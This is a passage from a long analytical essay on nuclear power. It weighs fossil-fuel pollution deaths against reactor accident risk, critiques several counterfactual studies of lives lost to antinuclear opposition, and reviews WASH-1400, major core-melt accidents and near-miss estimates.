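| Oil | 18 | About 95 |
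| Gas | 3 | About 16 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | About one every six years |

The death rates for coal, oil and gas come from Markandya and Wilkinson's *Electricity generation and health* (2007), which used European methods to trace the harm from each fuel. Long-term effects account for 88 to 99 per cent of the deaths, according to Our World in Data's notes on the figures.

These rates are probably too low for the world. They describe European plants, which have good pollution controls, and newer research has found air pollution deadlier than scientists thought in 2007. If the rates were right everywhere, electricity from fossil fuels would have killed about 280,000 people in 2021. Our World in Data calculates from newer studies that the figure is between 1.1 million and 2.55 million a year. That would make the rates four to nine times higher and put coal at 93 to 224 deaths per TWh.

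It is harder to say whether 25 is too low for American coal plants of the 1970s. Their pollution controls were poor by modern European standards, but fewer people lived downwind of them.

Our World in Data calculates the nuclear rate more simply, by adding 433 deaths from Chernobyl to 2,314 from the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan and dividing by the 96,876 TWh that the world's reactors produced between 1965 and 2021. The count leaves out harm from radiation in uranium mining, and most of the cancers that the linear no-threshold model would predict from small doses after Chernobyl. Including them would not change the ranking unless they raised the total about a hundredfold, enough to match the rate for gas.

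### Two closed plants in the Tennessee Valley

In 1985, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company that ran the largest electricity system in the country, shut both of its working nuclear plants, Browns Ferry and Sequoyah. In *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health* (2014), the economist Edson Severnini measured the effects of this sudden shutdown by comparing the 18 months before it with the 18 months after. The journal *Nature Energy* published the final version in 2017.

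The two plants had been producing about 1.8 TWh a month. After allowing for the weather, Severnini found that TVA's coal plants replaced the lost electricity about one for one. The Paradise plant in Kentucky nearly doubled its output and supplied about a quarter of the lost electricity. Particle levels in the air around Paradise rose by 27 per cent, according to an article on climatechange.ie.

Severnini then examined the records of almost 56,000 births. Birth weight shows the effects of pollution within months, while the diseases that kill adults take years to develop. After the closures, babies born in the county around Paradise weighed 134 grams less than those born near coal plants whose output had hardly changed. That is about 4 per cent of the average birth weight, and shorter pregnancies account for about a third of the difference. In Science News' *When coal replaces a cleaner energy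 source, health is on the line*, the epidemiologist Beate Ritz compared the effect to that of smoking a pack of cigarettes a day during pregnancy.

The evidence on electricity is strong, because the closures were unplanned and there are monthly records of each plant's output. The evidence on health is weaker, because it depends on a single county. Particle levels rose about as much around the Cumberland plant in Tennessee, where Severnini found no fall in birth weight. Severnini suggests that particles did harm only above 50 micrograms per cubic metre, a level exceeded around Paradise but not around Cumberland. But an effect near Cumberland would be hard to detect because there were few births there, and something else may have changed around Paradise. Severnini also found between two and a half and six times as much harm per microgram as a review of earlier studies would predict. Severnini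 did not estimate deaths.

The Tennessee Valley closures are also a poor example of a false alarm. NRC inspectors had recorded 652 violations at Browns Ferry between 1981 and 1984, and TVA closed the plant after problems with the instruments that measured the water level in one reactor. It closed Sequoyah after a contractor reported that operators could not safely shut down the reactors in an accident. Severnini argues, perhaps rightly, that the NRC would not have inspected the plants so closely without the public reaction to Three Mile Island, but the inspectors found real faults.

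Weak air pollution rules were partly to blame for what happened near Paradise. The federal limit on particles was then 75 micrograms per cubic metre, and the air there stayed below it even after the plant nearly doubled its output. With a stricter limit, TVA would have had to clean up its coal plants or find the electricity elsewhere.

### Germany after 2011

Germany provides a larger and more recent test. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government permanently shut eight of the country's 17 reactors within five months. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly power plant records to predict how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output.

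Makarin and colleagues report that Jarvis and colleagues put the closures' cost to society at 3 to 8 billion euros a year, mostly from the value they placed on lives lost to air pollution. The estimate depends heavily on how those lives are valued. An early draft of the Jarvis paper put the cost at about 12 billion dollars a year, and a later one gave a central estimate of 3 billion euros and a low one of 1 billion. Even at 3 billion euros a year, Jarvis and colleagues had trouble finding enough savings from avoided accidents and nuclear waste to justify the closures.

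The German and Tennessee studies both concern reactors that were already running. Closing such a reactor saves only the cost of running it, because the country has already paid to build it. The American utilities that cancelled reactors in the 1970s and 1980s also avoided much of the cost of building them, and could have spent that money on cleaner coal plants or on saving electricity. Replacing a reactor's output with coal does the same harm to health in both cases, but the overall loss is smaller if the reactor was never built.

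### Lives saved by the reactors that were built

The best-known estimate of the lives at stake covers reactors that were built. In 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented 1.84 million deaths from air pollution, assuming that fossil fuels would otherwise have generated the electricity that reactors produced between 1971 and 2009 (reported in Lang 2017, *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*).

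That figure is plausible. If coal had supplied all 96,876 TWh that reactors produced up to 2021, it would have caused about 2.4 million deaths at the European death rates. Gas would have caused about 290,000. Kharecha and Hansen's total covers a shorter period and is close to what coal would have caused, so it depends heavily on their assumption that coal would have supplied most of the electricity.

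Their estimate is good evidence that nuclear power has been worth having. But it cannot show how much harm the warnings did, because it covers only the electricity that reactors produced despite the warnings.

### What faster growth might have saved

Lang tried to estimate how many lives a larger nuclear industry would have saved in two scenarios. In the cautious one, the world keeps adding reactors at the mid-1980s rate of 30,000 megawatts a year until 2015. In the ambitious one, Lang fits a curve to the accelerating construction of 1960 to 1976 and extends it to 2015, which gives the widely quoted estimate of 9.5 million deaths avoided.

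The death toll depends on Lang's rates of 60 deaths per TWh for coal and 4 for gas. The published totals for deaths and carbon imply that reactors in the ambitious scenario replace about 156,000 TWh from coal and 30,000 from gas. At the European rates, that coal and gas generation would have caused about 4 million deaths. At the lower end of Our World in Data's revised range for coal, the toll would have been more than 14 million.

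A bigger difficulty is that the ambitious scenario depends on customers and falling prices. Lang assumes that each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity would have kept cutting construction costs by roughly a quarter, bringing American reactors down to $349 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, about a third of what they cost in the 1960s. Much of the coal power that Lang's extra reactors replace also came from China, where Western campaigners had little influence.

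Lang does not blame the critics for any of this, and states that the paper does not explore why growth stopped. People who quote its death toll often leave that out.

Poberejsky and Gex do name a cause, the Three Mile Island accident. They compared the United States with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other countries, choosing the weights so that its number of reactors matched the American one before 1979. The two were close in 1980, with 116 reactors in the synthetic control and 119 in the United States. By 2020 the synthetic control had 284 and the United States had 96.

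Poberejsky and Gex calculate that without the accident, nuclear power would have replaced all American coal plants by 2002 and all gas plants by 2010, preventing 2.3 million early deaths. They assume that the accident discouraged research that would have made reactors about three times as powerful. But new reactors worldwide averaged around 1,000 megawatts from about 1980 until at least the 2010s, and even the larger ones France later built were nowhere near three times that size. At the actual average size of American reactors, the 284 in the estimate would supply a little over half of American electricity, rather than the estimated 94 per cent.

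The choice of countries also biases the comparison towards a large effect. Poberejsky and Gex left out Belgium, Spain, Sweden and others that had also stopped building, because those countries had tightened their own rules. Most of the remaining countries kept building, so the imaginary United States was bound to keep building too. But orders for real American reactors had collapsed by 1975, four years before the accident.

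Their evidence on half-built plants is better. Utilities cancelled 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident. High interest rates contributed, but the accident probably did too.

### Coal, oil and gas interests after Chernobyl

The figure of 318 million lost years of life comes from a study by Makarin and colleagues that is mostly about politics. They found that after Chernobyl, countries with nuclear plants added an average of 0.3 fewer reactors a year than before, and that democracies accounted for almost all of the decline. An earlier version, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), reported that among democracies, the slowdown was greater in those with large fossil fuel reserves. The researchers suspected that coal, oil and gas interests had used the accident against a competitor.

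Those interests had long opposed nuclear power. In the 1960s, American coal companies, the miners' union, railways and some utilities ran a joint lobbying group against federal support for reactors.

Makarin and colleagues tested whether Chernobyl made such lobbying more effective by comparing donations from fossil fuel companies with votes on nuclear bills in Congress from 1979 to 2014. Members who received more of this money were more likely than others to vote against nuclear power, but only after the accident. The change was greatest on close votes and on bills that directly affected nuclear investment.

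Donations from fossil fuel companies rose by about 40 per cent relative to those from other companies in the 1986 election cycle, although that estimate does not meet the usual standard for ruling out chance. The increase seems to have come from more fossil fuel companies giving, since those that gave did not give detectably more.

The voting pattern is consistent with the theory that donations changed politicians' minds, but companies may also have donated to politicians who were already turning against nuclear power. Makarin and colleagues compare each member with his or her own earlier record, which accounts for lasting differences between members but not for members who changed their minds before they received the money.

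They also found that newspapers that had carried more fossil fuel advertising before Chernobyl published more articles critical of nuclear power after it. Newspapers with twice as much of this advertising published roughly a fifth more of these articles. Fossil fuel companies did not buy more advertisements after the accident, so if advertising influenced the coverage, editors probably wanted to keep existing advertisers.

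The British evidence is more convincing. Mining unions openly sponsored some Labour members of Parliament. Margaret Thatcher's government, which had defeated a long miners' strike in 1985, saw nuclear power as a way to rely less on coal miners. After Chernobyl, sponsored MPs each gave about one and a half more antinuclear speeches a year than expected from other MPs' records. The average MP gave about one every four years.

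MPs sponsored by other unions did not change in this way, and the miners' MPs did not speak more about health or clean water, so a general concern for public safety probably does not explain the change. But Parliament rarely voted on nuclear power, and Makarin and colleagues do not show that the speeches stopped a reactor.

This evidence complicates the claim that environmentalists were to blame, because some of the people who spread fear of reactors after 1986 had money or jobs at stake in coal. But it does little to explain why American utilities stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s, since the records of votes and donations begin in 1979.

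### How the 318 million years were calculated

Makarin and colleagues' July 2024 draft, which they label preliminary, gets from missing reactors to lost life in four steps:

1. They used satellite measurements of haze to compare the air over the nearest city before and after a nuclear plant opened. Leaving out China, haze fell by about a fifth.
2. They converted the haze into fine particles, and the particles into life expectancy, with published formulas. Multiplying by the number of people exposed gave 816,058 years of life for each plant.
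3. They multiplied the slowdown of 0.301 reactors a year by 34 countries and 38 years, which makes 389 missing reactors.
4. They multiplied 389 by 816,058 to get about 318 million years of life. A separate extrapolation gave 173 missing reactors in the United States and 40 in Britain, which correspond to 141 million and 33 million years.

They warned against taking the total literally because their pollution data begin in 2001, 15 years after Chernobyl. The amount of fossil fuel a new plant displaced may have been higher or lower in 1990 than in 2010.

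The calculation has other problems. The figure of 816,058 years is for a whole plant, which often has two or more reactors, but Makarin and colleagues multiply it by the number of missing reactors. The life expectancy formula is meant for people who breathe cleaner air over the long term, yet they count a reactor that would have opened in 2023 as much as one that would have opened in 1987.

A fall of a fifth in haze is also surprisingly large. Electricity generation causes only about 12 per cent of the world's air pollution deaths, according to research cited by Our World in Data, and the coal plant that a reactor replaces may be far from the nearest city.

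A rough check suggests that the total is far too high. If 389 reactors of 1,000 megawatts had opened at a steady pace over the 38 years and run at 90 per cent of capacity, they would have produced about 58,000 TWh. At the European death rate, generating all of that from coal instead would have caused about 1.5 million deaths, or about 15 million lost years of life if each person lost ten years. Makarin and colleagues' total is about 20 times higher. Even the highest of the revised rates for coal, 224 deaths per TWh, gives only about 130 million years.

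The date is also wrong for the United States. Makarin and colleagues count reactors when they begin operating, often ten years or more after a utility orders them. Every American reactor that opened in the late 1980s and 1990s had been ordered by 1973, so the number of operating reactors would have leveled off once those orders were finished, whether or not Chernobyl happened. Without the disaster, a few more half-built plants might have opened, perhaps including Shoreham. But 173 more American reactors would have required a wave of new orders, and there was no sign of one in 1986.

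Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* describes the accident as just one factor in the end of reactor construction in the United States. That fits the record of orders much better than the claim in *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, that the disaster ended construction there. The post based its claim on a graph of operating reactors, which is easy to misread because it does flatten just after Chernobyl. The accident mattered more in Italy, where voters and politicians turned against reactors that were already running.

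### Carbon emissions

Kharecha and Hansen also estimated that existing reactors had prevented 64 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions by 2009. The table lists this figure alongside the estimates for reactors that were never built. The figures for Lang's cautious scenario are calculated from the rates for coal and the low end of the published range for extra electricity.

| Estimate | What the researchers imagined | Human cost | Carbon dioxide |
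|---|---|---|---|
| Kharecha and Hansen | No nuclear power, 1971–2009 | 1.84 million deaths | 64 billion tonnes |
| Lang, cautious | Building continues at the mid-1980s rate | About 4.1 million deaths | About 69 billion tonnes |
| Lang, ambitious | Building accelerates as in 1960–76 | 9.5 million deaths | 174 billion tonnes |
| Poberejsky and Gex | No Three Mile Island accident | 2.3 million deaths | 55 billion tonnes |
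| Makarin and colleagues | No slowdown after Chernobyl | 318 million years of life | No estimate |

The carbon estimates depend as much as the death tolls do on how many reactors would have existed, but much less on which fuel replaced them. Lang assumes that coal plants emit a million tonnes of carbon dioxide per TWh and gas plants 600,000. A utility that built a gas plant instead of a coal plant therefore avoided only 40 per cent of the carbon dioxide, compared with nearly 90 per cent of the deaths.

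In Lang's ambitious scenario, more nuclear power would have avoided up to 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2015 alone, nearly a third of that year's global fossil fuel emissions. The warnings can't plausibly explain a gap that large, but even a smaller one matters because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries and coal plants run for decades.

Few people in the 1970s gave much weight to carbon dioxide when they compared coal with nuclear power. Governments did not set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change until 1988. In hindsight, critics who preferred coal were wrong about its effect on the climate, but most were not unreasonable at the time. They had less excuse for overlooking its effect on health, since the federal government had limited particle pollution since 1971.

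### How many of the deaths the warnings caused

None of the large totals measures the effect of the warnings, so an estimate has to start with the reactors that opposition may have stopped.

Opposition most clearly caused deaths where politicians or voters kept finished reactors shut, as at Shoreham on Long Island and Zwentendorf in Austria. At 60 per cent of capacity, Shoreham would have produced about 4.3 TWh a year. At European death rates per TWh, generating that electricity from oil would cause nearly 80 deaths a year, and generating it from gas about 13. But Chernobyl and the utility's own failures helped to close Shoreham, along with the warnings.

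Nobody knows how many of the plants that American utilities cancelled or never ordered would have run without the warnings, but a hypothetical case gives a sense of scale. If the warnings prevented 20 large reactors from running for 30 years at 60 per cent of capacity, about 3,200 TWh of electricity was lost. At European rates, the loss would have caused about 80,000 deaths if utilities burned coal instead, about 9,500 if they burned gas, and none if they didn't need the electricity. The revised rates for coal would raise the first figure to between 300,000 and 700,000. Deaths from the loss of American reactors alone would reach several million only if the warnings had stopped hundreds of them, or if coal were far deadlier than the European rates suggest.

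Some evidence suggests that opposition pushed utilities towards coal in particular. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* reports that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with stronger environmental politics, while coal plants did not. That difference would have given utilities in those states more reason to choose coal. The finding is a correlation, and those states may have differed in other ways. Higher wages, for example, could have raised the cost of nuclear plants, though they should have made coal plants more expensive too.

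How much blame critics deserve also depends on what they recommended. Those who asked for better emergency cooling wanted a safer reactor, which would still have replaced a coal plant. Campaigners who wanted utilities to burn coal until something better came along bear more responsibility for the pollution, because they proposed the substitution that caused it.

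## How often reactor cores melted, and whether scrutiny prevented more

More reactors would have meant less coal smoke but a greater chance of an accident. Makarin and colleagues admitted that they could not count the accidents that a smaller industry may have avoided. Counting them requires knowing how often reactor cores melt, and in the early 1970s there was almost no experience from which to estimate that.

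### Calculating the odds of a rare accident

Engineers estimate the frequency of such accidents with probabilistic risk assessment. They start with something that could go wrong, list the safety systems that would then have to work, and multiply the chances that each one fails. The table uses invented numbers to follow one path through a small event tree, which is a diagram of the possible outcomes.

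| Step | Chance | Frequency so far, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| The plant loses power from the grid | Once in 10 years | 1 in 10 |
| Both backup diesel generators fail | 1 in 50 each, so 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 25,000 |
| The crew cannot restore power before the core melts | 1 in 4 | 1 in 100,000 |
| The containment building fails | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A full study adds up many such paths. To find the chance that a system fails, engineers use a fault tree, which traces the failure back to the broken valves, bad switches and human errors that could cause it. They have records of how often valves and pumps fail, even if no core has ever melted.

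The multiplication is correct only if the failures are independent. Suppose that once in every 200 times the grid fails, a flood or a shared defect also disables both generators. The chance of losing both rises from 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 185, and the rate of core melts along this path rises from one in 100,000 reactor-years to one in about 7,400.

Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, gives two examples of calculations that depend on safety equipment failing independently. In 1966 General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million a year, because a reactor had three main safety systems and each would fail only once in a hundred years. The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had 13 backup generators. If each had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were independent, 12 would fail together about once in 100 billion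 years. In 2011 a single tsunami disabled 12 of the 13.

American engineers had already seen the same problem in the 1975 cable fire at Browns Ferry. The plant had several emergency cooling systems so that one could fail without disaster, but their cables ran close together, and the fire knocked out all of these systems at one reactor. Operators kept the core covered with water using pumps meant for other jobs, so it did not melt, and nobody outside the plant was harmed. The fire showed that duplicate equipment could fail together for a reason unrelated to the quality of the pumps.

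### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, applied this method to whole plants. The AEC began the study in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the NRC inherited it. The study cost about $4 million.

Rasmussen's team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. With the 100 reactors they expected by 1980, that meant a one in 200 chance each year. They thought the containment would eventually fail after a melt, most likely because molten fuel would sink through the floor. The soil would then trap nearly all the radioactive material except the gases. A large death toll would require the containment to fail early, in bad weather, with many people downwind.

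| Outcome | Chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Core melt, most likely killing nobody | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10 or more deaths | 1 in 3 million |
| 100 or more deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more deaths | 1 in 100 million |
| 3,300 deaths, the worst case calculated | 1 in 1 billion |

These figures cover only people who would die soon after the accident. The team also calculated that an accident with a one in a million chance would cause about 170 cancers a year for a few decades, or several thousand altogether. The executive summary mentioned the cancers but left them out of its charts, which compared reactors with fires, air crashes and dam failures. It stated that 100 reactors were no more likely to kill 1,000 people than a meteorite was.

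When the study came out, American reactors of this type had run for only about 200 reactor-years, and no core had melted. On that record alone, the true rate could have been as high as one melt in 67 reactor-years.

The NRC first praised the study as "a soundly based and impressive work". After critics attacked the calculations and Representative Morris Udall complained about the executive summary, the agency appointed seven experts in July 1977 to review it, led by the physicist Harold Lewis. They could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty, partly because data were scarce and nobody could reliably quantify failures with a shared cause. Lewis told the NRC that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe. The group also called event trees and fault trees the best tool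 available, given enough data.

On 18 January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted these findings. It withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable. It kept the method, mainly for comparing designs and types of accident, and told its staff to be wary of odds "well below the values set by experience". So by 1979 the regulator did not trust the tiny probabilities that the Hoover Institution's chapter faults activists for leaving out.

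The Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, disagreed with Lewis. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, it argued that the study's results were most likely too pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four. *WASH-1400* (1981), an article in *Nuclear Technology*, argued from the operating records of commercial and US Navy reactors that the core-melt estimate could not be too low. The article appeared two years after the Three Mile Island accident, but engineers did not discover how much of the reactor's core had melted until the mid-1980s.

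### Three accidents

The Three Mile Island accident began ten weeks after the NRC's statement. Pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down within seconds, as designed. A valve opened to relieve the pressure and then stuck open, and the operators took more than two hours to realise that they were losing water through it. That afternoon hydrogen from the damaged fuel burned inside the containment building, which withstood it.

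This was close to the most likely outcome of a core melt in WASH-1400, except that the molten fuel never got through the floor. Rasmussen's team had also identified small leaks and operator error as major causes of melts, while the critics of emergency cooling, like the regulators, had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. The study was therefore a better guide than its critics to which accident to worry about. According to *The Reactor Safety Study* (NRC, 2011), an article by the agency's historian, the Lewis report had made NRC staff reluctant to use risk assessment, and the accident revived the method.

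Chernobyl was a different kind of accident. In April 1986 the crew was testing whether the turbine, as it slowed, could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. They let the reactor's power fall too low, pulled out most of the control rods to raise it again, and switched off some of the safety systems. In this Soviet design, graphite sustained the chain reaction and the cooling water absorbed some of the neutrons, so the reaction sped up when the water boiled. When the crew tried to shut the reactor down, graphite sections on the rods briefly added to the reaction, and the power surged within seconds.

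Most Western reactors need water to sustain the chain reaction, so if the water boils away, the reaction dies down and only decay heat remains. Western reactors also have containment buildings, which Chernobyl lacked. Chernobyl is therefore a poor guide to how often a Western reactor will melt, or how much radioactive material will escape if it does. It is better evidence of what happens when a large core burns in the open air, the part of the warnings that nobody had been able to test.

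The reactors at Fukushima Daiichi were a General Electric design, so supporters of Western reactors cannot set the accident there aside in the same way. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. The reactors shut down and the diesel generators started. Less than an hour later a 15-metre tsunami flooded the site, and three reactors lost power and cooling, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Plants*. Over the next few days decay heat melted all three cores, hydrogen explosions wrecked several of the plant's reactor buildings, and the containments leaked. The authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people. This was much like the accident the AEC's task force had described in 1967, in which cooling fails and the containment cannot be relied on to hold.

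The same tsunami caused serious flooding at Fukushima Daini, a nearby plant, but one of its four power lines still worked. The operators kept control, and no core melted.

### Forecasts against the record

Commercial reactors have run for over 20,000 reactor-years, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*. At the rate in WASH-1400, one core would have been expected to melt in that time, but five melted, in three accidents. The table gives the rate for each count over 20,000 reactor-years, with its 95 per cent confidence interval.

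| What to count | Melts | Observed rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300 |
| Reactors | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 1,700 |
| Reactors, including smaller melts | 8 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 5,800 to 1 in 1,300 |

The last row uses Raju's list, which adds two partial melts at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980, and one at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989. Raju counts the Fukushima reactors separately because each also contributed to the total of reactor-years. That is the right way to estimate the risk at one reactor, but an estimate of how often such a disaster will happen somewhere should count the three Fukushima melts as one event. The ranges for five and eight melts are also too narrow, because they were calculated as if those three melts were independent.

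Counting each reactor separately, cores melted five times as often as WASH-1400 predicted, which is at the edge of the study's stated margin of error of a factor of five either way. The evidence against the forecast is weaker when counting accidents instead, because even if the true rate were exactly one per 20,000 reactor-years, there would still be an 8 per cent chance of three or more accidents by now.

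The study covered only American water-cooled reactors, which makes the test harder still. According to the totals in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018), the country's reactors had run for about 860 reactor-years before 1980. At the forecast rate, the chance of a melt in that time was 4 per cent. But by the time of the paper the total had reached 4,300 reactor-years, still with only one melt, and the chance of at least one had risen to 19 per cent. The American record therefore suggests that the forecast was too low but doesn't prove it.

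Other researchers got higher rates than WASH-1400, depending on what they counted. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten melts in 19,000 reactor-years, but many were in early research reactors. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compares the record with a rate of one melt in 10,000 reactor-years, twice WASH-1400's 1975 forecast, and still finds three to five melts where that rate would give about one.

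Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and warned that more than one could happen within a decade. The decade has passed without any. At about 450 reactor-years of operation a year, there was roughly a 30 per cent chance of a decade without a melt even if their rate was correct, so the absence of one is only mild evidence against their estimate.

Manufacturers now claim far lower melt rates than WASH-1400 estimated. Raju cites estimates of one melt in 1.4 million reactor-years for a French design, Areva's EPR, and one in two million for Westinghouse's AP1000. Raju calculates that the accident record rules out rates this low with near certainty, even if safety has improved steadily. But none of the reactors that melted was an EPR or an AP1000, so the record is better evidence against trusting the method's absolute numbers than against these two designs. Raju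 also counts Three Mile Island as a large release of radioactive material, although the containment kept nearly all of the material in.

Officials and critics were therefore wrong about different things. Before 1979 the industry and its regulators had thought a severe core melt hardly credible, but one happened at Three Mile Island within a few years of the construction boom. Half the core melted there without causing the catastrophe that critics had tended to expect from a melt. Fukushima gave each side some support, because its containments leaked badly enough to force the evacuation of towns but released far less radioactive material than the open core at Chernobyl.

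### Counting near misses

A single accident rate for the whole history of nuclear power may be misleading, because engineers fix the weaknesses that each accident reveals. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) sets out this objection to using past accidents to predict new ones. Researchers disagree about whether the fixes have worked. Rose and Sweeting found little or no sign of learning in the accident record. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* reports that accidents became substantially less frequent after Chernobyl, probably because of better technology and practices, with no clear change since.

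Five melted cores are too few to settle the matter, so Wheatley and colleagues used near misses, which are much more common. They counted each near miss as a fraction of a melt. A fault with a one in 100 chance of leading to a melt counted as a hundredth of one. They then added up the fractions and divided by the number of reactor-years. For example, two such faults and ten others with a one in 1,000 chance add up to 0.03 melts. If they occurred over 1,000 reactor-years, the rate would be about one melt per 33,000 reactor-years.

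With this method, Wheatley and colleagues found that the risk of a core melt at American reactors had fallen about a hundredfold since Three Mile Island. They credit the equipment that owners added and the lessons owners learned under the NRC's action plan after the accident. They cite an NRC estimate for 1969 to 1979 of one melt in about 430 reactor-years, roughly 46 times the rate in WASH-1400. They think the rate in recent years is likely below one in 10,000 reactor-years, and perhaps as low as one in 100,000.

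The size of the fall is uncertain. The NRC counted Three Mile Island as a certain melt, although the stuck valve might have closed. Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that this inflates the early risk. The fractions also come from incomplete risk models. Between 2000 and 2010, about 30 per cent of the significant near misses at American plants involved something the NRC's models did not include.

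From 1980 until the time of the study, American reactors ran for 3,440 reactor-years without a melt. At the NRC's estimate of the earlier risk, about eight cores should have melted in that time. Even at half that risk, there should have been four melts, and the chance of none was about 2 per cent. American reactors almost certainly became safer, unless the NRC's estimate was far too high.

Ted Nordhaus of the Breakthrough Institute makes a common argument against the regulators, that the added rules improved safety only at the margins because reactors were already very safe. He points out that Three Mile Island did the public no detectable harm, even though the plant had none of the safety measures that followed. That is a reasonable point about public health. But if the near-miss figures are even roughly right, the rules and the lessons of the accident together prevented several meltdowns.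 Each would have destroyed a reactor and tested a containment building, and Fukushima showed that containment can fail.

### Did the warnings make reactors safer?

The strongest objection to calling the warnings a false alarm is that heeding them may have prevented accidents. If protests and lawsuits made American reactors safer, then the critics deserve some credit for the lack of a second Three Mile Island, and that lack doesn't show they were wrong.

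Benson's study is a partial test of whether scrutiny prevented meltdowns. It uses the reports that plants must file about equipment failures, unplanned shutdowns and other safety problems, and covers 115 reactors from 1984 to 2020. A 1 per cent longer review for an operating licence was associated with about 0.4 per cent fewer reports. Reviews averaged 21 months before the Calvert Cliffs ruling of 1971 and 82 months for applications filed after it. Benson estimates that this increase would be associated with 42 per cent fewer reports.

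This does not establish that longer reviews prevented incidents. Reviews often ran long because a utility was short of money or no longer needed the electricity, which has little to do with scrutiny. Benson had no direct data on how well each plant was built, and relied on the experience of the firms that designed and built it. A plant might also file fewer reports because its managers are less inclined to report incidents. Most of the incidents were minor, so fewer incidents does not necessarily mean fewer core melts.

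The other results are less favorable to the critics. Benson found no connection between the number of reports and the length of the construction permit review, when most of the early legal battles took place, or between the number of reports and how actively the state government had intervened. Benson doubts that the states' objections improved safety much, since officials were often more concerned about evacuation than plant design.

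Such a comparison could miss the critics' main contribution, however, because the most important changes applied to every plant at once. The Union of Concerned Scientists helped force the hearings that produced a stricter rule on emergency cooling, and the rule covered reactors that were already running. If it made all of them safer, comparing one reactor with another would not reveal the improvement.

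Even so, it is hard to name a case in which the rule kept a core from melting. Its main purpose was to protect the core after a large pipe broke, and no American power reactor has ever had such a break. Critics may have made regulators more willing to act after Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island, but the rules that followed were responses to accidents that had already happened.

The industry also had its own reasons to improve. Owners knew that another accident at any plant could shut them all down, and Three Mile Island had shown that a melt could turn a new plant into a cleanup project within hours. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each member's reactors and grade how well the company runs them. INPO also circulates news of faults, which the industry had failed to do before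 the accident.

American reactors became much more reliable over the following decades. They ran at about 60 per cent of capacity in the 1980s and at 80 to 90 per cent from 2000, according to Wheatley and colleagues. Benson found that the average reactor filed about five incident reports a month in the mid-1980s, but about one every three months after 2001. The closure of old plants does not explain the drop, because the same reactor typically filed 97 per cent fewer reports in 2020 than in 1984.

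Most of that improvement came long after the protests had faded. Financial incentives probably explain part of it, since a reactor that keeps breaking down sells less electricity. Benson found that reactors filed about a sixth fewer reports after regulated utilities transferred the plants to companies that had to compete for customers. INPO's inspections and the NRC's new rules began at nearly the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

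Wheatley and colleagues estimate that reactors in northern and western Europe and Canada had a lower risk of melting than American ones over their whole history, and a similar risk after Three Mile Island. The group includes France, where opponents had little power over reactor design, which suggests that an engineering-minded state utility could run reactors safely without much public pressure. But the group also includes Sweden and West Germany, where opponents had more influence, and the European estimates are much less precise than the American one. French and German engineers could also learn from American research and the American accident.

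The warnings probably made some American reactors safer, mainly by leading to an independent regulator and better emergency cooling. The accident at Three Mile Island probably did more, although the response to it might have been slower and less thorough without the warnings. There is no sound way to estimate how many melts the critics prevented, but all the causes together prevented at most the several melts implied by the near-miss figures.

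There is stronger evidence that precautions reduce the risk of a core melt than that protest does. The owners of the Beznau plant in Switzerland spent about half a billion dollars on protected backup safety systems, and the plant's estimated risk of a core melt fell sharply around 1990. At Fukushima, the owner's engineers calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres, but the company had not strengthened the plant's defences when a tsunami hit three years later. Putting generators and their switchgear on higher ground might have saved all three cores.

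## How much harm radiation did

A very large dose of radiation kills within weeks, and doctors can recognise the cause. A small dose, if it kills at all, does so through a cancer that appears years later and looks like any other cancer. Researchers can't count those deaths directly, so they estimate them from the doses people received.

### From doses to deaths

The usual calculation relies on the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which treats cancer risk as proportional to dose all the way down to zero:

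expected deaths = number of people × average dose × risk per unit of dose

Multiplying the first two terms gives the collective dose, in person-sieverts. A sievert is 1,000 millisieverts (mSv), so one person-sievert could be 1 mSv to each of 1,000 people. For the third term, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose advice most governments follow, puts the risk of fatal cancer at about 5 per cent per sievert, or one in 20,000 per mSv.

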